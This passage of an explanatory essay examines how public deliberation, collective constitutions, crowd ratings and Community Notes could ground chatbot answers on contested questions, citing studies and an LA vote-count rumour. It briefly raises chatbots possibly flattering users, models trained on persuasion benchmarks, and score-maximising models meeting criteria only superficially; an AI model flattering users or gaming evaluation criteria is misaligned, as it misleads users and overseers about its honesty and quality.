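Later forums moved to other subjects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an October 2024 round on how AI agents should personalise their services. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in India and the United States then discussed how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Microsoft, PayPal and other companies collaborated on that forum. These are reasonable questions for companies to ask, but they don't help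 settle whose authority a chatbot's answers should rest on.

Deliberative polling doesn't require a company to set the agenda. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals from a Colorado consumer protection law. However, that law covers algorithms that make decisions about people, not chatbots.

### Testing chatbots against deliberative polls

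Developers can also use deliberative polls to judge a chatbot's influence on its users. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views in the same direction as deliberation does. It used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the US part of the Meta forum. The other polls covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules.

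The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, while the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of the people who had them said their views had changed.

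Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was significant for the questions about AI (p = 0.01) and for those about other policies (p = 0.02). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects.

Hewitt and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbots' influence is broadly desirable. But they acknowledge that experts have to choose the information in a poll's briefings, and chatbots draw heavily on expert sources too. Polls and chatbots may move opinion in the same direction because they give people similar information. That would reassure someone who trusts those experts, but not a critic who suspects both polls and chatbots of class capture.

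Chatbots did not bring the parties closer together. The researchers measured partisan distance as the gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's rating on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but grew by 0.03 after the chatbot conversations, a change indistinguishable from zero. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. Deliberative polls also last much longer and have people talk with their opponents, in person or on a call, and either difference might matter more than flattery.

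### Why its developers don't want models trained on it

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that their benchmark is "not meant to be a target for model optimization". A developer would be using it as a target if they rewarded a model whenever it moved users' opinions the way a deliberative poll did. The paper treats a zero or negative correlation as a reason to investigate, and does not claim that a perfect correlation would be ideal.

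A chatbot can produce the right change in people's views by the wrong means, such as a faulty argument or a one-sided account. People value deliberative polls for how participants reach their conclusions. Training a model only to reproduce those conclusions would not reward it for preserving that process, and would in effect train it to persuade.

The polls may also be a poor guide on a particular question. A chatbot might give someone accurate information that the poll's participants never saw, and training would then penalise the chatbot for improving on the poll. People in a different random sample might also have changed their minds in a different direction. Kroner Dale and colleagues have to assume that the difference wouldn't have been dramatic.

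### Cost and the number of topics

Fishkin's method has produced more than 150 polls in 50 countries since the 1980s, according to Kroner Dale and colleagues. These polls cover very few of the topics a chatbot has to answer questions about. Each poll needs briefings, experts and a willing sample, and its results can go out of date. For example, Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant information had changed since the most recent poll.

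Fishkin's point about sample size addresses the problem of large populations, but not the number of topics. Software moderators should make each poll cheaper, and the Meta forum attracted nearly twice as many participants as its organisers planned for. Kroner Dale and colleagues think regular polls are feasible if someone funds them. They plan to test new models with simulated users and run human experiments only when the simulation gives unusual results. But simulated users can't supply the deliberation, so the benchmark will still need new polls.

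A developer could cover many issues with a few polls by asking about general rules, as the Meta forum did, instead of about each issue. One poll on when a chatbot should present several perspectives could guide its answers on immigration, abortion and future disputes. The developer would still have to turn the participants' preferences into instructions a model can follow.

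## The case for constitutions written with public input

A collective constitution lets the public vote on the rules a chatbot uses to choose between answers, since people can't vote on every answer it gives. Like a deliberative poll on general rules, it can guide answers on many subjects at once.

People also have less chance to bend a rule towards their own side if they choose it before they know which questions it will apply to. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) cites a related argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who disagree about a principle may still accept it if the process for choosing it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

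### The 2023 experiment

Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. They asked 1,002 American adults who already knew something about generative AI to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, the consultation tool that groups people who vote alike. Each person voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

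Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything too garbled to understand. They also removed requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Polis then placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divided the map into clusters, which produced two opinion groups. To find statements that both groups supported, the researchers calculated what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

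consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of the group votes "agree". If 95 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B agree with a statement, it scores only 0.475, however large group A is. This score applies bridging to rules instead of notes or answers.

The lowest score among the statements included in the public constitution was 0.723. If both groups agreed at the same rate, that score required agreement from about 85 percent of each. This is a demanding standard, but it resulted from the researchers' decision to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution. That document contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the public's list until they also had 95. Matching the length made the two constitutions easier to compare, but a longer company document would have lowered the threshold for public agreement.

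The median statement scored 0.70, and Huang and colleagues take this high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. That inference relies heavily on votes for statements such as "AI should be respectful", which few people in either party would oppose. Two statements raised an old political dispute, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed because the groups did not agree on them.

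### From statements to training rules

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". The result, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles. One is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic", and another is to choose the one with "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Under others, the model should favour facts over opinion and encourage users to look at other sources. About half the concepts also appear in Anthropic's own 58 principles, but the public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. None of the public principles names a kind of source the model should trust.

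Even careful merging can change what people asked for. The principle about "all sides of a situation" combines three statements. Two of them mention politics, one in a request for all sides of "a question or political disagreement" and the other in a request for information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum". The merged version doesn't mention politics, so it applies to every subject, including those where one side is wrong.

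The organisers also influenced the content by supplying 21 statements to get the voting started. Huang and colleagues think these probably made no material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least four of the statements reached the final constitution almost word for word, and three of those four came from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants endorsed them, so they belong there, but it is harder to describe them as the public's own ideas.

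Anthropic then used the list to train a chatbot with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does much of the rating that people would otherwise do. The rating model compares two candidate replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from many such choices. For comparison, the researchers trained a second chatbot on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training text and the random seeds.

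### What changed and what did not

The public constitution didn't make the model less capable. The model scored 72.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge and language, compared with 72.4 percent for the model with the company's constitution, and 85.6 percent on school mathematics, compared with 85.2 percent.

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, race and religion. The test uses questions that give too little information to answer, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

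People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On harm, the company's model scored 22 and the public one 0, but it is unclear which did better because the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead on this kind of scale means winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

Rules that both opinion groups had approved did not measurably change the political tilt that conservative critics complain about. On questions from American opinion surveys, both models gave answers closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. The rules may have been too general to counteract what the model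 had learned elsewhere.

The public model answered some factual questions that the other model declined to answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. On climate change, the public model first replied that it doesn't make such judgments, then reported that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the replies don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

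The model treated objectivity as a reason to report the scientific consensus on climate. Most defenders of expert bodies would welcome that result, but participants had voted for objectivity rather than for a particular authority. A critic who thinks the consensus reflects class interests would object that experts still supplied the answer, even though the public chose the principle.

### OpenAI's survey of replies

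OpenAI instead asked people to judge particular replies, then derived general rules from their judgments. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal reply is a matter of opinion. For every prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good reply.

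OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The participants, who never read the Spec, agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

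The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the Spec matches public preferences. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training and not because of the Spec. The average also covers many uncontroversial subjects. For contested questions, the most relevant result is that disagreement was concentrated on politics and conspiracy theories.

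OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed new wording, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported it. In the other, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But the first method would not work with a million participants, because no researcher could read all their comments.

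Two summaries by AI vendors, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same account of what happened to the proposals. They report that OpenAI adopted a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, including content about a specific politician or party, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. Many participants wanted to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused, citing the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported, until it had done more research on safeguards.

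The refusal on political content is defensible because participants judged one reply at a time, and a message tailored to one voter can look harmless even if ten million such messages would not. But a company that overrules the public on political speech, whatever its reasons, keeps authority over the subject where people most distrust the company.

### Turning ratings into scoring criteria

The rankings show which reply people preferred but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the criteria from the same survey to learn the reasons. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria that a reply might meet and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

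The full version keeps all these criteria, even when they conflict. A reply earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest score any reply could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly. A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average is worth 6 × 2 = 12 points. Participants didn't see one another's additions, so a criterion that one person added and rated 9 has only that rating and is worth 9 points, three quarters as much.

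The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, which are meant to be compatible, and a reply's score is the share of them it meets. For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the core criteria are that a reply should cite pilots and academic studies, argue both sides thoroughly, avoid implying that poorer people are lazy, and discuss the effect on people's incentive to work.

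These criteria are far more useful than "be objective", because two people could check a reply against them and mostly agree on the result. They also specify whose evidence counts, mainly researchers'. But the last criterion also requires an explanation of how a subsistence-level income can preserve the incentive to work. This requirement seems to come from a participant's suggestion, and it means every reply must argue for a claim that economists might want to test first.

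Hitzig and colleagues checked the scores with 982 people, some from the original survey and some new. When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering on about three quarters of pairs. They therefore predict this crowd's overall preferences fairly well, but any one person's only weakly.

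CoVal selects core criteria by average rating, with no bridging requirement, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria often reflect the dominant views among participants. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are "as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones". That is a moral position, which many people hold but some religious parents asking this question would reject. Under the 2023 rule, a statement like this would have needed strong support from both opinion groups.

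OpenAI's researchers present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. They warn that a model trained to maximise the scores might learn to meet the criteria only superficially, and that the scores do not measure quality.

### Public aims and expert rules

*Chain of Alignment* (2024), by Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, presents a third design, in which the public sets the aims and experts write the specific rules for achieving them. A model then scores replies against these rules. The team tested the method on mental health prompts, where the public could agree almost unanimously on aims and clinicians wrote the rules.

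As in a deliberative poll, this division of labour suits questions that mix fact and value. But mental health is a favourable case, because nearly everyone wants a distressed user to end up safe and a recognised profession knows something about how to help. On abortion, people disagree about the aim itself. On the minimum wage, they might agree on helping low-paid workers, but the answer could depend heavily on whether the experts chosen were labour economists, business owners or union researchers.

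No major AI company is publicly known to have trained a released chatbot this way. OpenAI's exercise was similar in that staff turned public preferences into rules, but they were OpenAI's own researchers and started from people's reactions to chatbot replies instead of from agreed aims.

### How much a general rule decides

Suppose a user asks whether stricter gun laws reduce crime. One reply summarises the academic research and gives a conclusion. Another gives equal space to researchers who favour stricter laws and those who doubt they work, and leaves the conclusion to the user. A third includes the experience of gun owners and police officers alongside the studies. Supporters of each reply could quote the public constitution to defend it as objective, balanced and grounded in facts.

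The principles can also conflict. The principle about presenting all sides is a reason to include a claim that most researchers reject, while others require the model to avoid misinformation and anything it isn't confident about. The constitution doesn't rank the principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such tradeoffs to the model, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

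OpenAI sets a stricter standard for its own document. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it writes that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", and that rules should expose disagreements instead of hiding them behind agreeable language. By its test, two readers should be able to agree on whether a reply to a realistic prompt clearly follows the rules. A rule to be "as unbiased and objective as possible" would fail that test on gun laws and most other contested questions.

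Better drafting can't fully solve this, because the agreement threshold itself favours vague rules. In the Meta forum, 65 percent of American participants ended up approving of chatbots that draw primarily on global authorities such as the World Health Organization. If both opinion groups supported such a rule at that rate, it would score 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, far below the 0.723 that the 2023 constitution required. People who distrust a source will oppose a rule that relies on it, but they can still support a rule that only requires answers to be "objective", since each person can assume the word refers to sources they trust.

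General rules can still forbid insults, discourage a model from pretending to be certain, and make it answer a question about the moon landing that it might otherwise dodge. They also give users a public standard to cite when they complain. But on a contested question, they narrow the range of acceptable answers much less than the level of agreement on the rules suggests. CoVal narrows the range further by attaching criteria to particular prompts, but this requires the public to consider each prompt, which a constitution was meant to make unnecessary.

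### Who keeps the final say

In both exercises, the company made the final decisions. Anthropic and CIP decided which statements to remove, where to set the threshold and how to word the principles, and the public model was an experiment run alongside Claude. At OpenAI, staff from several departments approve the final changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals for rules higher in its hierarchy, which neither users nor developers can override.

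Both companies could give public input more weight and still keep their vetoes. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant. A second vote on the finished wording would be easy to add. In 2023, it would have given participants a chance to notice that a rule about political balance no longer mentioned politics.

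## Is agreement between opponents a guide to truth?

A rule to be objective doesn't tell a chatbot which claims are true. Supporters of bridging think agreement between opponents can help identify them. Jay Baxter of Community Notes says that people who usually disagree tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate, which is a claim about truth as well as trust. Whether he is right depends largely on whether the two sides make the same mistakes.

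### Why independent errors matter

Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785, gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of 3, about 75 percent in a group of 11 and about 98 percent in a group of 101.

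Both conditions can fail. If a common misconception lowers p to 0.4, the majority in the group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. And if everyone on one side repeats the same commentator, a million of them provide no more evidence than one voter, just as Goldman's blind followers add nothing to the expert they follow. This is a good reason to care more about whether a note appeals to both sides than about how many supporters it has.

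Requiring both sides to approve a note is like having a jury of two that must be unanimous. Take an invented case in which half of all notes are true, and each side endorses 80 percent of the true notes and 30 percent of the false ones. The chance that a note is true, given one side's endorsement, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

If the sides err independently, the chance that a note is true, given both endorsements, is

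(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.32 / 0.365 ≈ 88%.

Requiring both sides to agree improves accuracy but leaves out many true notes, since both sides endorse only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of them. The result also depends heavily on how much the two sides' errors overlap.

| The two sides' errors | Joint endorsement is right | True notes it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Coincide completely | 73% | 80% |
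| Coincide on half the notes, independent on the rest | 79% | 72% |
| Independent | 88% | 64% |
| Never overlap | 100% | 60% |

If the errors coincide completely, the second endorsement adds nothing. The last row shows the best case for bridging, in which left and right each believe only falsehoods that flatter their own side, so they never endorse the same falsehood. Real raters probably come closer to this case on partisan scandals than on subjects where everyone reads the same few sources.

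A developer can learn much less from disagreement. If errors are independent, 37 percent of all notes persuade exactly one side, and 43 percent of those notes are true. A developer who treated a split as a sign of falsehood would therefore discard many true claims.

Letting people learn from each other can be worth some loss of independence. *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians* reports two experiments, with 180 and 240 participants, in which people judged 20 political statements, saw what others thought and then revised their answers. Only information from a politically mixed group made them more accurate than a control group. But *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) concludes that overt political signalling limits the benefit of pooling judgments, which may be a reason to keep notes anonymous.

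### Lay crowds against fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether politically balanced groups of laypeople could match professional fact-checkers. Facebook gave the researchers 796 links, favouring posts that were about civic or health topics, widely shared or probably misleading. They removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening, then drew 207 articles at random from the rest. Facebook's software classed 109 of these as political. Three fact-checkers researched all 207 articles, while 1,128 American laypeople each rated 20 after reading only the headline and opening. Half of the laypeople also saw the publisher's web domain.

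Among people who saw the publisher, the average rating of 22 laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66. The fact-checkers correlated with one another at only 0.62. This sounds as if the crowd beat the professionals, but the comparison flatters it, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them and so easier to match. If fact-checkers are interchangeable, a fourth would correlate with the average of the other three at about

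0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72.

The crowd did well for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, but one more professional would probably have done better. In another test, described in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, the best crowd methods reached 68 percent, against a benchmark of 69.4 percent for professionals, and the researchers concluded that no method matched a single fact-checker.

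Allen and colleagues included hard cases in their study. Their fact-checkers agreed unanimously on 102 articles and split on 105. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher at least 90 percent of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74 to 78 percent of the time when they had split. Part of that drop may be due to errors in the fact-checkers' verdicts, since a two-to-one vote is weak evidence of the truth. The crowd did not do significantly worse on political articles than on others, although the fact-checkers agreed less about the political ones.

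Democrats matched the fact-checkers more closely than Republicans did, yet a crowd of only Democrats was not significantly better than a mixed one. Allen and colleagues explain that errors cancel out in the average when they are uncorrelated, as Condorcet's theorem requires. They averaged the ratings without requiring both sides to endorse an article, so their study supports consulting a balanced crowd more directly than it supports giving each side a veto.

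### How accurate the notes are

The most reassuring figures on Community Notes come from a research letter that a team led by the University of California, San Diego published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. The team analysed 657 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, mainly about adverse events and conspiracy theories (Scimex, *Community notes can help counter COVID-19 vax misinformation on X (formerly Twitter)*). Reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist then assessed a random sample of 205 notes (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). They found 97 percent of the sample entirely accurate, 2 percent partially accurate and 0.5 percent, or one note, inaccurate (ASCP, *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds*, 2024).

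Vaccines are politically divisive in the United States, but most of these questions were not hard. PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X* quotes one of the researchers as saying that notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". Crediting bridging with the notes' accuracy would also require knowing how many of the notes that failed the bridging test were accurate. If 95 percent of them were, the test added very little accuracy.

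Data from the pilot give a rough idea of how accurate notes are before raters filter them. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) had two fact-checkers assess 461 tweets that pilot members had called misleading between January and June 2021. About three quarters of the tweets were political. The fact-checkers agreed with 79.4 percent of the notes. The gap between this figure and the 97 percent accuracy found after bridging can't be attributed to bridging alone, because the topics, dates and judges all differed.

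Partisanship strongly influenced which tweets people criticised. Among notes by writers whose politics the researchers could infer, 67.1 percent were about false tweets that favoured the other party, and 16.2 percent were about true tweets that favoured it. Another 11.8 percent were about false tweets that favoured the writer's own party, and 4.8 percent were about true ones. The more politically extreme half of the writers wrote twice as many notes as the other half, and both halves were 79 percent accurate. Partisans seem to have looked for false tweets that favoured the other party, and most of the tweets they criticised were false.

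By these figures, notes were right about 81 percent of the time when they criticised the other party's tweets, but only about 71 percent of the time when they criticised tweets from the note writer's own party. This counts somewhat against the idea that people criticise their own side only when the evidence is overwhelming. It doesn't refute the idea, because the rates also depend on how many false tweets each side posted, and few notes criticised the writer's own side.

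Martel and colleagues also asked 2,380 Americans to flag false or misleading items among 80 headlines. False headlines accounted for 77 percent of the flags from the more politically motivated half, compared with 61.5 percent of those from the other half. The false headlines came from the fact-checking site Snopes, so fact-checkers had already debunked all of them. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, a 2025 preprint by the same researchers, reports that politically motivated users also give high-quality ratings to other people's notes.

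More recent research tends not to measure accuracy. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reviews fifty helpful notes against X's own quality criteria. Li and Bakker measured helpfulness, and found that raters preferred AI notes to human ones on health and conspiracy theories but showed little or no preference on posts about AI-generated content. They suggest that the AI writer does better where authoritative sources already exist. Bozkurt and colleagues cite research in which notes tended to address simple problems, such as doctored images, while fact-checkers took on more complex or contested claims. The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how accurate notes would be on, say, the effects of immigration on wages.

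All the accuracy figures also use professionals as the standard. beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* gives the abstract of a study that instead uses agreement among diverse raters to judge whether a post is misleading. By that test, users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The researchers say raters' political bias can't explain the difference, but to call the posts misinformation they have to assume that agreement is a guide to truth.

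Neither kind of study can show who is right when opponents agree with each other but disagree with experts. A critic who distrusts fact-checkers will not be persuaded by evidence that crowds match them. The evidence supports using a balanced crowd as a cheap approximation to fact-checking, but gives little reason to let the crowd overrule fact-checkers.

### Does equal approval favour factual answers?

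A chatbot's answer is longer than a note and usually contains several claims, so approval of the whole answer is weaker evidence that any one of them is true. Stray and colleagues still expect maximum equal approval to push answers towards fact. They think readers will disapprove of weak arguments for their own side and of misleading or manipulative arguments for the other, so the winning answer would contain the strongest fair argument for each. They have not tested this, or whether such answers would give people more accurate beliefs.

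They cite Martel and colleagues' work as evidence that a partisan process can be effective. But the survey participants in that work were told to look for false headlines, and the note writers had volunteered to find misleading tweets. People in the PARETO study rated an answer's fairness and their trust in the AI, among other things, but nobody asked them to look for errors. Someone reading about the minimum wage might object to an argument that sounds unfair but not notice an invented statistic.

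Readers may also see an accurate answer as unfair. Stray and colleagues discuss the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. They expect readers to find an answer less fair as its arguments for the other side get stronger. If so, an accurate fact that damages a reader's side could lower approval as much as a misleading one.

Suppose an answer that includes a sound but unwelcome study scores 0.74 with one side and 0.55 with the other, and a version without the study scores 0.67 and 0.66. Neither version scores higher with both sides, so maximum equal approval favours the one without the study. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the developer has removed propaganda or evidence. One side's dislike of a sound finding can also keep a true Community Note from appearing on X.

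Errors that both sides share are harder to catch because nobody complains about them. If Community Notes had existed in March 2020, a note denying that COVID-19 was airborne could have cited the World Health Organization, and raters on both sides might well have approved it because they relied on the same source. Training a model on approval would not discourage such errors.

Researchers could test the hypothesis fairly easily by planting known errors in some of the balanced answers. Some errors would favour the left, some the right and some neither. If approval fell only when an error hurt the reader's side, bridging would be a reasonable check on partisan falsehoods but not on ordinary mistakes.

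### Factual questions and value questions

Approval from both sides is useful evidence on factual questions, but it shouldn't settle them. It adds almost nothing when a good record exists. Michigan's voter registration deadline, for example, is the same whether or not both parties like the answer. Objections from one side are probably more useful than joint approval, because they give the developer a reason to check a factual sentence again. The developer should keep the sentence if the evidence still supports it.

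The jury theorem is of little use on value questions because it assumes that there is a right answer and that each voter is more likely than not to find it. Some philosophers think moral questions have right answers, but nobody can check how often a given group of voters finds them. Agreement can show that people with opposed values find the same answer acceptable, which is a good reason to prefer that answer when no expert can settle the question. Agreement does not guarantee fairness, since two sides can agree on an answer that harms people who belong to neither, such as children or non-citizens.

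The question about a $15 minimum wage needs both kinds of judgment. A developer could check the claims about jobs and prices against economic research, then ask supporters and opponents whether the answer treats the tradeoff fairly. If one side disliked an accurate estimate of job losses, the developer could explain it better or describe its uncertainty, but should not delete it to even out the scores.

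## What to answer when opponents do not agree

When raters don't agree on a Community Note, X doesn't show it. A chatbot can't stay silent, because users will draw some conclusion even from a refusal. A developer who based answers on agreement between opponents would therefore need a second rule for questions on which the opponents disagree. If Community Notes is any guide, that rule would determine most contested answers.

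### How often agreement fails

Most proposed notes never appear. *Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) covers fifteen languages with more than 1,000 notes. On average, 10.9 percent of the notes in these languages reached "helpful" status, raters found about 3 percent unhelpful, and the other 86 percent never got a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research in which 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never had one that reached "helpful". The share of successful notes had broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

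Some hidden notes are poor and others get too few ratings, so not every hidden note is a lost correction. But the same 2025 review cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising content.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) sorted roughly 27,000 notes from the year to March 2025 by subject. Politics and conflict made up 22 percent, social and civil issues 9 percent, health 8 percent, conspiracy theories 4 percent and disasters 3 percent. About half of the notes dealt with soft news, such as culture and lifestyle. These shares cover only notes that X displayed, so we can't tell from them how many political notes failed. The conspiracy theory category is more informative, because most of its notes addressed fringe beliefs, such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing, while claims that elections were stolen were less likely to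 get a note.

ISD's analysts also checked the 25 notes with the most votes by hand. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had published only two. Those notes had plenty of ratings, so disagreement is probably the reason. In another sample, of 50 widely seen posts with false claims about who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the main problem was that nobody had written a note. Just over 20 percent of the posts had a visible note, and fewer than 15 percent of the rest had even a proposed one. A chatbot can make up for a missing note by writing an answer itself, but that doesn't resolve disagreement among raters.

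### The Los Angeles vote count

Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on June 2, 2026. On the night of June 3, the Associated Press' automated results feed updated in two steps. It first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, and a left-wing challenger, Nithya Raman. Sixty seconds later it added the votes for a group that included Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. In total, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). But someone took a screenshot between the two steps that seemed to show Pratt had received none of the 24,000 new votes.

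One post reading "0/24,000" got 4.6 million views. Elon Musk boosted accounts that made the claim, and the rumour grew as Pratt slipped from second place to third. Officials from both parties denied it. Governor Gavin Newsom's press office called it a lie, and Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and said that "each candidate received votes in every update".

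*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports, from data downloaded on June 10, that X had shown none of the 60 notes that contributors and AI writers had proposed on 29 posts. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight defended it.

Nearly all of the notes had enough ratings but were deadlocked, according to a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings. The article concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. The dashboard's label doesn't show who objected or why, but a partisan split is the most plausible explanation, and the bridging formula would keep a note with such a split from being shown, as it did with the one-sided note in the earlier example.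 Additional notes that divided raters in the same way would not have been shown either.

AI systems also made mistakes. X's Collaborative Notes tool confirmed that results "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes", citing NBC News and Wikipedia. It had verified that the screenshot was genuine, but not the conclusion people were drawing from it. The tool later corrected the note.

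### An AI note writer before the midterms

Later in 2026, the same author built an AI note writer to correct election rumours before the November midterms. Several models pick out requests for notes, look for evidence, draft corrections and check one another's work. She approves each note before it goes to raters.

The first difficulty was finding the facts. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot may have to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has said. A chatbot that searches the web can have the same problem, so even a developer who wants to defer to election officials may end up deferring to the press.

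Accurate notes also failed to win raters' approval. When a false claim spread that Texas Democrat James Talarico had been hospitalised in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts. About 2 percent had reached "helpful" status when she checked, and her bot's note had received only five ratings. She had also hoped to add background, such as research on how rare voter fraud is, but raters often rejected anything beyond a reply to the post's specific allegation.

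The bot did much better with a note on what causes body odour. X bases an AI writer's daily limit on its hit rate, which rewards operators for avoiding elections, so the bot had begun writing about health. Her account covers one bot and isn't a systematic measurement, but the incentive applies to every AI writer on X.

### Declining and deferring

A developer can have the chatbot decline to answer, defer to expert bodies, lay out the main views, or weigh the evidence itself. The Los Angeles claim can be checked, while the dispute over abortion is mostly about values.

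| Fallback | "Did Pratt get none of 24,000 votes?" | "Should abortion be legal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Leaves the screenshot unchallenged | Avoids a verdict but may also withhold the arguments |
| Defer to expert bodies | No, according to county records | Reports the law and the medical evidence, which don't settle the moral question |
| Lay out the main views | Risks treating the rumour as one side of a debate | Explains the main positions and the reasons for them |
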